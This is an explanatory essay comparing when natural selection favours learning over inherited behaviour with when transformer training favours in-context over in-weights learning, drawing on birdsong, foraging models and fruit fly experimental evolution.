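# When selection favors learning over hardwired behavior, in evolution and in transformer training

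## What counts as learned and as hardwired, in an animal and in a transformer?

An animal can inherit a useful behavior, which then appears in nearly every member of the species without example or practice, or it can acquire the behavior from experience. Biologists who study the evolution of learning ask when natural selection favors acquiring a behavior over inheriting it. Machine-learning researchers have recently met a similar question in the transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies today's large language models. They have found that training can leave a transformer with an answer stored inside it, or with a way of working out the answer from its input text. The two fields use the word "learning" for different processes, which makes the comparison easy to muddle.

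### Learned, inherited and in between

In the biological theory, learning is a change in an individual's behavior caused by its own experience. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, point to a published list of more than 50 definitions and propose a deliberately broad one that covers machines and groups as well as organisms. They say a system learns when it processes information from its surroundings and changes as a result, both in what it could do and in how it reacts to that information. Requiring information from the surroundings excludes maturation, since a body that develops on a genetic program alone uses nothing from outside it. Counting changes in what the system could do includes silent learning, in which an animal stores something and never acts on it. Experimenters mostly have only behavior to go on, so in practice they use the narrower behavioral definition.

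Young male regent honeyeaters, a critically endangered Australian species, learn their song by imitating older males. The zoo population began with nestlings that conservationists collected in 1995, so its young males grew up without wild adults to copy, and they sing an abnormal song that resembles the warbling of juveniles. Over three breeding seasons, Appleby, Langmore and colleagues (2026), in *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird*, tried to teach zoo-bred birds the wild song. Recordings failed, as did a single adult tutor in a large group of juveniles, but small groups with a live adult worked. At the start, only two males in the zoo population, both of wild origin, sang the wild song. By the end, 32 did, or 42% of the males, and their songs were statistically indistinguishable from the wild reference. Tutoring methods varied along with year and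 site, so the study is weak evidence on why small groups did better, but much stronger evidence that the song depends on the birds a male grows up with. Tchernichovski, Eisenberg-Edidin and Jarvis (2021), in *Balanced imitation sustains song culture in zebra finches*, provide a stricter test. Fostered pupils copied their tutors as accurately as the tutors' own offspring did, so genetic differences can explain little of the variation in copying.

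Hardwired, or innate, behavior is fixed by inheritance and appears without the relevant individual experience. Touchton, Seddon and Tobias (2014), in *Captive Rearing Experiments Confirm Song Development without Learning*, took spotted antbird eggs from nests in Panama, hatched them in captivity and raised the chicks in sound-attenuating chambers. Of the five birds that reached maturity, two had heard no tutor song, and three had heard recordings of a related Amazonian species for an hour a day. All five progressed from babbling through fragments of song to full adult song, the quickest at 79 days, and their songs did not differ significantly from those of 32 wild birds.

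The sample was only five birds, and an infection prevented any chicks from a second year's eggs from completing the experiment. One of the three birds that heard the other species sang notes with odd peaks reminiscent of it, so Touchton and colleagues do not rule out a trace of copying. They also do not rule out practice, since the birds could hear themselves. But the antbirds developed their songs without a song model to copy, and the definition's "relevant experience" means only such a model. Touchton and colleagues note that eastern phoebes sing normally even after experimenters deafen them, so phoebes do not need to hear themselves.

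Proving that a behavior is innate is harder than proving that an animal learns it, because experience begins before birth. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) describes experiments by Gilbert Gottlieb in which duck embryos' experience of their own calls, inside the egg, helped produce their seemingly instinctive preference for the calls of their species. Experience is easier to control in insects. Fruit flies with no previous experience prefer to lay their eggs on fruit that contains limonene, a citrus compound, and this choice helps protect their offspring from parasitic wasps.

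Inheritance often determines what an animal is apt to learn, and experience determines the rest. The biologist Peter Marler and his colleagues exposed young swamp sparrows to syllables from their own species and from song sparrows. Williams and Lachlan (2022) recount in *Evidence for cumulative cultural evolution in bird song* that the birds put only swamp sparrow syllables into their own songs, whether or not the tutor songs arranged those syllables in the normal swamp sparrow way. So an inherited filter limits which syllables a swamp sparrow learns to sing, but it leaves much open. Note types differ between populations in New York and Pennsylvania, which Williams and Lachlan take as a sign that culture, not inheritance, determines the particular types.

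Such a filter is not always strict. *Mechanisms of Cultural Evolution in the Songs of Wild Bird Populations* describes Klaus Immelmann's old finding that zebra finches, which normally sing songs rich in harmonics, accurately copy the purer tones of strawberry finches that foster them. This kind of bias may determine which song a young bird learns only when it has a choice of tutors. Biologists use the term "prepared learning" for an inherited readiness to learn some associations more easily than others.

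Learning is one kind of plasticity, the capacity of one genotype to produce different traits in different conditions. Water fleas of the genus *Daphnia* show plasticity well because they can reproduce by cloning, which lets researchers expose genetically identical animals to different water. The review *Daphnia as a versatile model system in ecology and evolution* describes how the fleas may grow helmets, longer tail spines or small neck spikes in water that carries chemicals from predators. In one species, the swelling under the neck spikes begins to grow in the late embryo, according to *Predator‐induced shape plasticity in Daphnia pulex*. Few people would call this learning, because the flea inherits a rule (if this chemical, then this armor) and the environment only determines which branch of the rule applies. A learner can acquire a response that its inheritance did not specify, as when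 a bird learns the song of another species.

### What a transformer is, and what training does to it

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The transformer is a type of neural network that works on sequences. In a language model, the sequence is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position draw information from the positions before it, in amounts that depend on how well their contents match. Further arithmetic then transforms the result. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token.

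A transformer computes with two kinds of numbers. The weights are multipliers that stay the same from one input to the next, and a large model has billions of them. The activations are intermediate results, which the network computes again for each input.

Training sets the weights. They start out random, and the network at first predicts badly. For each training example a formula, the loss, measures how badly; the usual one is L = −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, a p of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6 and a p of 0.9 a loss of about 0.1. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. The list of those slopes is the gradient, ∇L, and gradient descent moves all the weights a small step against it:

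θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the weights and η is the step size. Practical training averages the gradient over a batch of examples and adds refinements, but the principle is the same. The update may be repeated hundreds of thousands of times or more. Once the trained model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed.

The context is the sequence a model receives as input when it makes a prediction, such as a question, a document, worked examples, or the model's own earlier output. It affects the prediction only through the activations. None of it carries over to an unrelated input unless someone includes it again.

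### Two places an answer can come from

Suppose a transformer is trained on many pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a number as its label, and one character always has the label 417. After training, the model is given a new sequence in which that character appears only at the end, as the query, after other characters and their labels. The context doesn't reveal the label, so a correct answer of 417 must come from the weights. In a second test, a coin toss decides which of two characters that never appeared in training is labeled 0 and which is labeled 1. The context contains a few labeled drawings of each, and the query is a new drawing of one of them. The weights can't store the answer because the labels were assigned after training, so a correct answer must come from the context.

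In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) built one test for in-context learning and one for in-weights learning, and their terms are still in use. In-context learning is the use of examples in the current input to get answers right, with no change to the weights. In-weights learning is the use of information that training has stored in the weights; it is slow and takes many examples. Researchers had earlier produced in-context learning deliberately, by training networks on sequences in which the labels changed from one sequence to the next. Language models developed it without any such design, which raised the question of what in the data causes it.

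Both probes have rough counterparts in experiments on birds. Asking for a familiar label with no example in the context is like raising an antbird in silence, and assigning labels at random is like moving a zebra finch egg into a strawberry finch's nest. Each removes or contradicts one possible source of the behavior, so any behavior that remains must come from the other. Without such a probe, the two sources are hard to tell apart. When a familiar character appears in the context with its usual label, as it often does when the training data have the clustering that Chan and colleagues call burstiness, the model can get the label from either its weights or the context, and the output is the same.

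The two kinds of learning also overlap. A transformer with random weights cannot use examples in its context. Training must first produce weights that match a query to earlier items and carry the right label forward. In-context learning therefore depends on something that training stored, just as a honeyeater's learning depends on a brain that its genes helped to build. The two kinds differ in whether a particular fact, such as that this character goes with 1, is in the weights or in the context. An answer can draw on both. In the coin-toss example, the weights determine which differences between two drawings matter and which are only handwriting, while the context supplies the label, much as a swamp sparrow inherits its filter and hears the song from a tutor.

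Whether in-context learning counts as learning depends on the definition. A definition that requires changes in connection strength excludes it, because no weights change. *Categorizing experience-based foraging plasticity in mites* separates immediate changes in behavior, which rely on existing neural circuits, from delayed changes, which need time to build circuits and consolidate memories, and reports that "learning" usually refers to the delayed kind. In-context learning has the timing of the immediate kind. It also looks more like working memory than long-term memory. Dukas (2004), in *Evolutionary Biology of Animal Cognition*, defines working memory as a small set of neuronal representations active over a short time. The better argument for calling in-context learning a form of learning is that the model can respond correctly to a pairing that was not yet set when training ended, an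 ability the water flea, with its inherited set of responses, does not have.

### Outer loops and inner loops

Slow processes that produce fast learners are common in nature. Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, describes several such processes, nested inside one another. Evolution works across generations and gives a species general expectations about the world. Within its lifetime, an individual uses these expectations to learn the structure of whole families of tasks, which lets it adapt quickly to a single new task. In an early experiment that Wang recounts, monkeys met a new pair of objects every six trials, and only one object in each pair brought a reward. The best policy is to guess on the first trial and use the outcome to choose on the other five. The monkeys learned to do this only after long training on many pairs. Memory of earlier objects was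 useless for a new pair, but the training had taught them how to learn from one trial.

The slow process is called the outer loop, and the fast learning inside it is called the inner loop. The working correspondence between animals and transformers is as follows.

| | Animal | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Outer loop | Generations of evolution | Steps of training |
| What the outer loop changes | Genes in a population | Weights of one network |
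| Inner loop | A lifetime | A context |
| What carries the inner loop | Changes in the nervous system | Activations |
| Answer supplied by the outer loop | Hardwired behavior | In-weights learning |
| Answer found in the inner loop | Learned behavior | In-context learning |

The fifth row causes most of the confusion. Training a network is learning by almost any standard, including that of Lövdén and colleagues, so the term "in-weights learning" is reasonable. But the correspondence pairs in-weights learning with instinct, because an answer in the weights is there before the context begins, as an instinct is there before the relevant experience.

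Training could also be compared with an animal's lifetime, since both adjust connections through experience. Wang's scheme, which has a lifetime in the middle and fast adaptation inside it, allows that comparison. Comparing training with evolution is a choice, justified only if the conditions that favor learning in animals also favor in-context learning.

Training "selects" or "favors" in-context learning only by analogy. Natural selection acts on a population whose members differ, and heritable traits spread when the individuals that have them leave more offspring. Dukas notes that a cognitive trait can evolve only if individuals vary in it for genetic reasons. Gradient descent usually changes a single network, with no reproduction or death, and it calculates the direction of each change, whereas mutations are not directed toward improvement. In both processes, changes that improve a score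 tend to accumulate, the score being reproductive success in evolution and the loss in training. Saying that training favors in-context learning literally means that steps that lowered the loss also moved the weights toward using the context.

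## When does evolution favor learning over instinct?

Environmental change can select both for learning and against it, which Dunlap and Stephens (2016) describe as a paradox in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*. Theorists have long explained learning as an adaptation to change, because an instinct that suited an animal's ancestors can become harmful when conditions shift, while a learner can adjust. But change also makes past experience less useful. If food moves at random from day to day, a bird gains nothing by remembering the kind of bush where it last found some.

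### Persistence within a life and between generations

The biologist David Stephens proposed a solution in *Change, regularity, and value in the evolution of animal learning* (1991). He distinguished how well today predicts tomorrow within one life from how well parents' conditions predict their offspring's. According to *On the Evolution of Learning*, he concluded that learning is advantageous when events change between generations but are regular within a generation. Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, describe these two conditions as the field's consensus, though they reject one of them.

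Experience is useful only if conditions persist within a lifetime. If today's conditions don't help predict tomorrow's, a learner can only guess, whether or not generations resemble each other. When experience is useful, the case for learning also depends on how much conditions persist between generations. If the food has been under the same kind of bush for thousands of years, selection can build in a preference for that bush, and a young bird avoids the mistakes it would make while learning where to look. If the food is under a different kind of bush in each generation but stays there for a bird's whole life, an inherited preference is usually out of date and the bird has to learn.

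### The reliability-and-certainty rule

Dunlap and Stephens turned the idea into two quantities that an experimenter can control. Their early paper on the subject is *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009). In *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) calls the two quantities the fixity of the best action and the reliability of experience, and reports that their interaction determined when learning evolved in fruit flies.

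The rule follows from a few premises. An animal chooses between two actions, and a right choice is worth V more than a wrong one, in units of fitness (expected reproductive success). One of the actions is the best in a fraction p of generations, where p is at least 0.5 because the animal can inherit whichever action is more often right. An animal born with that action earns pV on average. A learner follows its own experience, which points to the best action with probability q, and it pays a cost c for learning. It earns qV − c. Learning therefore pays when qV − c > pV, or

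V(q − p) > c

If the right action adds V = 1 to fitness, the inherited action is right in 70% of generations (p = 0.7), and experience is right 90% of the time (q = 0.9), the learner gains 0.2. Selection then favors learning as long as the process of learning lowers fitness by less than 0.2. If the inherited action is right in 95% of generations, the same learner loses 0.05 even when the process of learning doesn't lower fitness at all. Doubling V raises the limit to 0.4 in the first case, but selection still favors the inherited action in the second because q is still smaller than p.

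If learning doesn't reduce fitness, selection favors learning when q is greater than p and instinct when q is less than p. On a square with p on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical axis, the boundary between the two is the diagonal. If learning reduces fitness by c, the boundary moves up by c/V. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) call this the flag model in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* and apply it to foraging bumblebees.

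Within-life persistence enters the rule through q. Suppose an animal identifies today's best action with accuracy a, and the action remains the best one tomorrow with probability s. Then its experience is right tomorrow if it judged correctly and nothing changed, or if it judged wrongly and the world switched to match its mistake:

q = as + (1 − a)(1 − s)

With a = 0.95 and s = 0.9, q is 0.86. With s = 0.5, q is 0.5 however accurate the animal's judgment is. So change within a life lowers q, while change between generations lowers p. The paradox goes away because p and q are on opposite sides of the inequality.

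The same reasoning applies to prepared learning. Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, give a simple model of its fitness value. In a later review, they argue that the reliability and frequency of events determine when it should evolve. Animals that can judge food by smell or color should evolve to learn more readily from smell if smell has been the better guide.

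### When the two mistakes cost different amounts

The rule is simple because it assumes that both correct choices are equally beneficial, both mistakes are equally harmful, and experience is equally reliable in both conditions. Few real decisions are like this. A mouse that runs from a harmless rustle wastes a little energy, but one that ignores an owl may die.

Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, study this case with a prey animal that receives uncertain cues about predators. The animals do not learn. They either react to the current cue or ignore cues and always defend. Using the cue saves effort when no predator is there, but leads to a loss when the animal misses one. Selection favors cue use when the savings minus the losses exceed the cost of the sensor. If the effort saved and the loss from a missed predator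 both equal V, and the cue is wrong equally often with and without a predator, this condition becomes V(q − p) > c. The rule of reliability and certainty is therefore a special case of theirs, with a cue in place of experience.

When some mistakes do more harm than others, a fixed response can beat following a cue that is right more often. Suppose a predator is present 30% of the time, and an animal loses 10 units if it fails to flee from the predator and 1 unit if it flees for nothing. An animal that always flees makes the right choice only 30% of the time but loses just 0.7 units on average. An animal that follows a cue that is right 80% of the time, whether or not a predator is present, loses 0.6 units to missed predators and 0.14 to false alarms, or 0.74 in total. It does slightly worse because it sometimes fails to flee from a predator, which is the more harmful mistake.

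The cue user can do better with the same sensor by fleeing at weaker cues. If the noise follows a bell curve, as in the model, it could miss only 5% of predators while raising false alarms on about 48% of the occasions without one. Its loss would fall to about 0.49, well below that of the animal that always flees. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths find that the transition to using information requires this sort of trade-off between errors, since a new sense is likely to be unreliable. The same applies to learning if a learner can inherit a bias towards the safer mistake, so that its decisions depend on both inheritance and experience, as they do in the swamp sparrow.

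### The price of finding out

The constant c in the rule obscures what may be the most important drawbacks of learning. Part of c is the upkeep of a nervous system, but much of it is the benefit an animal misses while it is still learning the best thing to do. Economists call this missed benefit an opportunity cost.

A small calculation shows how it works. Suppose an animal makes n decisions in its life and spends the first k of them trying things at random, so that it is right half the time. After that it is right with probability q. Over its life it beats an animal with an inherited choice if

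k/n < (q − p)/(q − 0.5)

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.9, learning beats instinct if the trial period takes up less than half of all decisions. With p = 0.85, it must take up less than one eighth. For an animal that needs ten trials, learning is therefore better only if it makes more than 20 such decisions in its life when p = 0.7, or more than 80 when p = 0.85. Lifespan matters as well as the state of the world, and researchers have also found it useful to vary lifespan in simulated agents.

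More trials make experience more reliable, but with diminishing returns. If a single observation is right 75% of the time, the majority of three independent observations is right about 84% of the time, and the majority of five about 90%. An animal whose inherited choice is right 80% of the time should not trust one such observation over that choice, but it should trust the majority of three if gathering them takes little enough time, energy and risk.

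In *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior*, Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009) built a model in which the disadvantages of learning arise from the behavior itself. Simulated foragers search for food in patches that become poorer as they eat, and the best time to leave a patch depends on how good the others are. One type of forager inherits a fixed threshold and leaves when it has waited too long for its next unit of food. Learners start from an inherited threshold and revise it after each patch by averaging the old value with the rate at which they just obtained food, including travel time. Another inherited number, the learning factor, determines how much weight the latest patch gets. The model adds no separate penalty for learning, but learners travel more in order to sample patches, don't feed while travelling, and sometimes leave a good patch too early.

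Eliassen and colleagues compared each type's food intake over a season of 4,000 time steps, and they also ran foragers that were given perfect information. This let them separate the efficiency of learning, or how well learners can forage, from its value, the amount by which they outperform the fixed type. Learning was most efficient where food arrived steadily, conditions changed little over the season and patches were alike. But the fixed threshold also does well there, because there is little to learn. Learning was most valuable where conditions changed during the season and where patches differed, although both kinds of variation made learning harder.

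Their example is an arctic fox. In early spring it may find a reindeer that has starved, a large but rare meal, but it can learn almost nothing from a few such finds about where the next will be. Months later it hunts eggs and chicks on a bird cliff, where it succeeds often and its success varies between parts of the cliff in a regular way. The fox has much more to gain from paying attention on the cliff. Paying attention can even do harm if chance plays too large a role. In the model, when food came in a few large, random items, foragers that judged each patch by their own luck did worse than foragers that stayed for a fixed time in every patch.

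Two species of parasitic wasp show a similar difference in nature. Eliassen and colleagues cite observations that both the specialist *Cotesia rubecula* and its generalist relative *Cotesia glomerata* use a simple, unresponsive strategy when their hosts are spread evenly. The generalist adjusts its behavior to recent encounters when it searches for a host that lives in dense clusters, because finding one such host is good evidence that more are nearby.

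The best learning rate also depends on the environment. A learner that gives heavy weight to recent experience does well when its information is accurate and conditions are shifting. Where patches differ greatly, one unusual patch can mislead it, and a slower learner is less easily misled. An animal may therefore inherit a learning rate suited to its surroundings, as well as the ability to learn.

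### Too many situations to inherit

All the models so far compare a learner with an animal that has one fixed response or one fixed threshold. Dridi and Lehmann object that this is the wrong comparison. Many animals inherit whole sets of responses, each triggered by its own stimulus, as the water flea does with its armor. Such an animal copes with varied conditions without learning. To explain why learning evolved, we therefore have to explain why inheritance could not supply the whole set.

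Changes between generations are one reason, and Dridi and Lehmann propose that sheer number is another. Their animal meets N different stimuli, each with its own correct response, and these never change from one generation to the next. It can store m pairs of stimulus and response. Evolution determines how many of those slots, g, hold inherited pairs, and the remaining m − g slots hold recent ones that the animal has learned and will forget if it does not meet the stimulus again soon. If every stimulus is equally common, the average payoff is

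f(g) = (g/N)·π_C + (1 − g/N)·[P_L·π_L + (1 − P_L)·π_U]

Here π_C is the payoff of a correct inherited response, π_L that of a learned one, π_U that of a guess, and P_L the chance that a stimulus without an inherited response is still in memory. A learned response is never better than a correct inherited one. P_L falls as g rises because fewer slots remain for learning. If P_L did not fall, it would be best to fill every slot with instinct.

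The stimuli also arrive in blocks, so the animal meets only a small set of them for a while before the set changes. Let m = 10, and let the payoffs be 1 for an inherited response, 0.9 for a learned one and 0.5 for a guess. With ten stimuli in the world, an animal with ten instincts scores 1 and gains nothing from learning. With 1,000 stimuli, ten instincts cover 1% of what it meets, and it scores 0.505. If it instead uses all its slots for learning, and each block has five stimuli and rarely changes, it has met the current stimulus within its last ten encounters about 89% of the time and scores about 0.86.

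If the block changes at every step, however, the same learner almost never meets a stimulus again in time to use what it learned, and it scores 0.504, slightly worse than the animal with ten instincts. So complexity can favor learning even without change between generations, but only if the environment stays stable long enough within a life for the animal to use what it learns.

The conclusion depends on how many situations one inherited response can cover. In the model every stimulus takes up its own slot, whereas an inherited rule such as "avoid anything large that approaches fast" would cover thousands of situations in one slot. Inherited and learned responses also compete for the same limited capacity. Dridi and Lehmann justify this as a trade-off in the body's resources, even if the two are not in the same part of the brain. Other assumptions work against learning, since the learners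 have no long-term memory, lose everything about a stimulus once they forget it, and compete with instincts that are always right. The argument looks sound for stimuli that have little in common, such as the faces of neighbors or the landmarks around a nest, but weaker where a few broad rules would do.

### Other ways to cope with change

Besides learning or making a fixed choice, a population can keep up with slowly changing conditions by changing its genes, which biologists call genetic tracking. Suppose the best action switches every 1,000 generations, and after each switch selection needs 50 generations to replace the old instinct with the new one. Over the long run each action is best half the time, so p looks like 0.5 and the simple rule strongly favors learning. Yet the population's instinct is right in about 95% of generations. The long-run average misses this because it ignores how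 long the best action persists across generations.

Kronholm (2022), in *Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes*, simulated several strategies in one population. The environment rises and falls in a regular wave, and each full wave takes R generations, with R between 1 and 10,000. Individuals live for five time steps and see a cue to the current state of the environment, which ranges in quality from useless to perfect. They can evolve to adjust to the cue once in early life or repeatedly, to inherit a new average trait, to vary at random, or to pass on chemical marks on their genes that prepare offspring for the conditions the parent experienced. Each adjustment carries a fitness penalty. The plasticity in this model is an inherited response to a cue, not learning, but the same problem of timing applies.

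At R = 1, the environment goes through a whole cycle in every lifetime, so no fixed trait can suit all five steps. At R = 10,000, it moves by less than a thousandth of its range in a lifetime, so genetic change has plenty of time to keep up. At R = 10, the environment has moved only a fiftieth of a cycle between the parent's last observation and the start of the offspring's life, so the parent's information is almost up to date.

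Earlier theorists had suggested an order that fits these numbers: plasticity for changes within a life, preparation by parents for somewhat slower ones, and genetic adaptation for the slowest. Kronholm found that preparation by parents evolved at intermediate rates of change if the cue was reliable and the strategy reduced fitness fairly little, but it always brought smaller benefits than plasticity within a generation. A poor cue or a large loss of fitness can therefore rule out a strategy even at the rate of change that suits it. Predictability also mattered in a recent experiment with fruit flies, though the experiment concerned heat rather than learning. In *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, flies evolved better survival at high temperatures when the fluctuations were predictable and changed their reproduction when they were not.

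When conditions change quickly and no cue predicts them, a lineage can hedge its bets by producing varied offspring, so that some always suit the conditions. Suppose there are two traits, each right in half of all generations, and that animals with the right trait leave 2 surviving offspring while animals with the wrong one leave 0.5. A lineage with one fixed trait doubles when its trait is right and halves when it is wrong, so over time it stays the same size. A lineage that gives each trait to half its offspring multiplies by 1.25 every generation, and after ten generations it is about nine times as large.

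The simple rule V(q − p) > c adds up average payoffs, but growth multiplies across generations, which gives learning an advantage the rule leaves out. With the same numbers, an instinct that is right in 80% of generations multiplies its lineage by 64 over a typical ten generations, eight good and two bad. Learners that are right only 70% of the time, but err independently of one another, multiply by 1.55 in every generation and by about 80 over ten. They grow more even though q is smaller than p. The advantage disappears if a change makes all the learners err in the same generation, as happens with the instinct.

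Animals can also copy others. Copying avoids the effort and risk of trial and error, but it is only as good as the animal copied. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying can therefore spread without benefiting the population. When copiers are rare, they nearly always copy animals that have learned directly from the present environment, so their information is good. As copiers multiply, they increasingly copy each other, and their information may be out of date. Their success falls until it equals that of individual learners, and the mixture stabilizes. Individual learners do equally well whether or not others copy them, so the population ends up no better off than it was without copying.

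Turner, Moya and colleagues (2023), in *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning*, point out that many such models oversimplify individual learning, because a learner can give up some fitness to find out the best behavior for certain. In their simulation, every agent learns by trial and error among several behaviors. The best behavior is rewarded 90% of the time, and the others less often. Agents with a particular inherited trait also start life by copying the preferences of a successful member of the previous generation. The best behavior changes between generations with a set probability.

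Frequent change worked against copying, as the older theory predicts. A larger number of possible behaviors favored copying, even when change was frequent. A newcomer choosing at random has a 50% chance of starting with the best of two options but only a 1% chance with a hundred, and even outdated information can narrow the search. In this model, copying gives individual learning a head start rather than replacing it, because agents can correct outdated initial preferences by trial and error. The model does not cover instinct, because Turner, Moya and colleagues considered only behaviors that can be learned and left out changes slow enough for selection to fix a behavior in the genes.

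An animal can also do better by not learning when its competitors learn. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of five animals that repeatedly choose between two actions, where each animal earns one point for every other animal that chose differently. If all choose at random, each earns 2 points per round on average. Suppose instead that four of them learn and the fifth always chooses the second action. The learners shift towards the first action until both actions earn them the same, which happens when they choose the second action one third of the time. Each learner then differs from the fifth animal two thirds of the time, so the fifth animal earns 4 × 2/3 ≈ 2.67 points per round on average, while each learner still earns 2.

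The simple rule doesn't apply when the best action depends on what others do, as it often does in small groups that compete for resources. McNamara and colleagues let the inherited biases of learners evolve in a game in which some animals find food and others take a share of it. After 50,000 generations of asexual reproduction, one population contained three inherited types: one overvalued food it had taken from others, another overvalued food it had found, and the third was nearly unbiased and depended more on experience.

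### Which kind of change matters

Walasek, Panchanathan and Frankenhuis (2025) found, in *The evolution of reversible plasticity in stable environments*, that the ability to reverse a trait can evolve even when conditions stay the same throughout an animal's life. Earlier models mostly agreed that it evolves when conditions change within a life. In the 2025 model, animals scatter at birth into patches that never change and are of two kinds, for example dangerous or safe. No animal can see which kind it is in. It inherits an expectation about how common each kind is, and in each period of its youth it receives one free but fallible cue. It then builds a trait one step towards one of two targets, waits, or dismantles what it has already built.

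The animals combine expectation and cues by Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how well it predicts the evidence. If an animal expects a safe patch with probability 0.7 and then gets a cue of danger that is right 75% of the time, its belief in safety falls to about 0.44, so danger is now more likely. If the cue is right only 55% of the time, the belief falls only to about 0.66. In general, one contrary cue outweighs the expectation exactly when the cue's reliability is greater than the expectation's certainty, which is the rule q > p again. If the animal expects safety with probability 0.9, two contrary cues that are each right 75% of the time make safety and danger equally likely, and a third makes danger more likely.

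When inherited expectations were informative, dismantling was most common among animals with moderately reliable cues. Animals with poor cues ignored them and followed the inherited expectation, while those with excellent cues built the right trait early and seldom had to revise it. Moderately reliable cues were good enough to act on but led a few animals to build the wrong trait. The effect also depended on how much animals could remove at once. If they could remove only one step at a time, dismantling was never strictly better than the alternatives, only as good. If they could remove everything at once, it was sometimes the single best choice late in youth. Building and dismantling had no drawback except the time they took, so a real animal would have less reason to undo a trait if doing so had other drawbacks.

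"Stable" here means stable within a life. Offspring can land in a different kind of patch from their parents, so an animal's inherited expectation may be wrong. Experience is a good guide because the patch doesn't change during the animal's life. These are Stephens's conditions for learning. Walasek and colleagues show that an animal can have reason to revise its expectations even in a world that doesn't change, as long as it starts out uncertain.

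Dridi and Lehmann's result conflicts more directly with the consensus, because learning evolves in their model even though the correct response to each stimulus stays the same in every generation. McNamara and colleagues write that biologists generally agree that learning helps animals deal with changes in space or time, but they cite the complexity model and the reliability-and-certainty work as sides of a debate about which aspects of change matter. Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "change". The word may mean that the best action differs between generations, differs between places, or shifts during a life, or that an animal keeps meeting new situations whose best responses are constant. In Dridi and Lehmann's model, the environment does not change between generations, yet animals have no useful instinct for most of the stimuli they meet. In the simple rule, p for those stimuli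 is the success rate of a guess.

On this reading, selection favors learning in all the models when experience can provide an answer that inheritance doesn't, but the models differ in why inheritance doesn't provide it. A researcher testing the complexity argument must therefore vary the number of situations while keeping the right responses constant, whereas a test of Stephens's argument must vary the right responses while keeping the number of situations constant. Dunlap and colleagues found that theorists define change in markedly different ways from model to model, and they argue for standard measures of it. They also report that still only a few studies directly test when learning evolves, in either living or digital animals.

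## Do animals evolve to learn when the theory says they should?

By 1940, psychologists had bred better learners among rats by letting only the best ones reproduce. Such breeding shows that learning ability varies genetically, but it is a poor test of the theory, because good learners get to breed however much the ability harms them. Experimental evolution is a fairer test. Researchers set the living conditions but don't choose which animals breed, so a gene for better learning spreads only if its benefit outweighs any harm to growth, survival or egg-laying.

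### Fruit flies and bitter fruit

Female fruit flies feed on the fruit they lay eggs on, so they can learn which kind to avoid. Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, describes an experiment on this choice that he and Tadeusz Kawecki published in 2002. They set up eight selected and eight control populations from 2,000 flies caught in Basel, Switzerland.

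In every generation, 150 adult flies from each population spent nine hours in a dark cage with two dishes, one of orange juice and one of pineapple juice, both set in agar. For the first three hours, one dish in the selected cages also contained quinine, a bitter substance, and the flies laid under 2% of their eggs on it. The bitter fruit was pineapple in one generation and orange in the next. The researchers replaced both dishes with fresh ones without quinine after three hours and again after six. They bred the next generation from 250 eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had not been bitter. A fly therefore left more offspring if it connected the bitterness with the fruit and still avoided that fruit hours later. The control flies went through the same routine without quinine, and the researchers took their eggs from the same fruit.

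An inherited liking for either fruit was right in half of all generations, so p = 0.5 in the reliability-and-certainty rule. Experience always indicated the right fruit for the selected flies (q = 1), but only half the time for the control flies (q = 0.5). The rule therefore predicts that learning will improve in the selected populations and stay the same in the controls.

The selected flies evolved to learn better. At the start, quinine in the first three hours had no detectable effect on where flies laid eggs later. From generation 15, the selected flies laid significantly more eggs on the right fruit than the control flies in the middle three hours, and from generation 17 in the last three as well. When neither fruit had been bitter, they chose between orange and pineapple just as the control flies and the original stock did, so they had not evolved a taste for one fruit. Mery estimates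 that by generation 23 their learning gave them a 15% advantage in fitness, if a fly's contribution to the next generation is proportional to the share of its eggs on the right fruit.

The published record covers 51 generations. At generation 27, an accidental insecticide poisoning wiped out one selected and one control population and reduced others, one of them to about 20 adults. The researchers suspended selection for five generations. The flies improved more slowly afterwards, probably because the survivors carried less genetic variation.

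In further tests, the selected flies learned faster and remembered longer than the control flies, though the control flies could eventually learn as much. The selected flies avoided a bitter fruit after a single 45-minute exposure. Control flies needed three exposures to learn to avoid pineapple and five for orange, but after seven exposures they avoided the bitter fruit as strongly as the selected flies did. Two hours after five exposures, Mery could detect no remaining effect in the control flies, while the selected flies still avoided the fruit after three hours.

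Flies could also do better in this experiment by telling the two fruits apart more easily, but Mery found no sign of that. The selected flies were no better than the control flies at detecting diluted juice, and both groups had the same preferences when neither fruit had been bitter. He adds that a firm conclusion about discrimination would require a different kind of test.

### What better learning costs a fly

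Mery found two fitness disadvantages in the same populations. The first affects every fly with the genes for better learning, even one that never learns anything. At generation 37, he put ten eggs from a selected or control population into a vial with ten eggs of a white-eyed laboratory strain and counted how many adults of each kind emerged. With 125 milligrams of yeast, selected and control larvae survived equally well. With 50 or 25 milligrams, the control larvae competed better. Inbreeding can weaken small populations, so he repeated the test on crosses between populations with the same selection history and got almost identical results.

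The second disadvantage comes from using the ability to learn. At generation 57, Mery exposed groups of 100 flies to a fruit made bitter with quinine every day for 24 days, alternating between pineapple and orange. Other flies from the same populations lived under the same conditions without quinine. The daily exposure lowered egg production in the selected populations but not in the control populations. The selected flies' learning improved for about twelve days and then declined, although the decline was significant in only two of the five populations.

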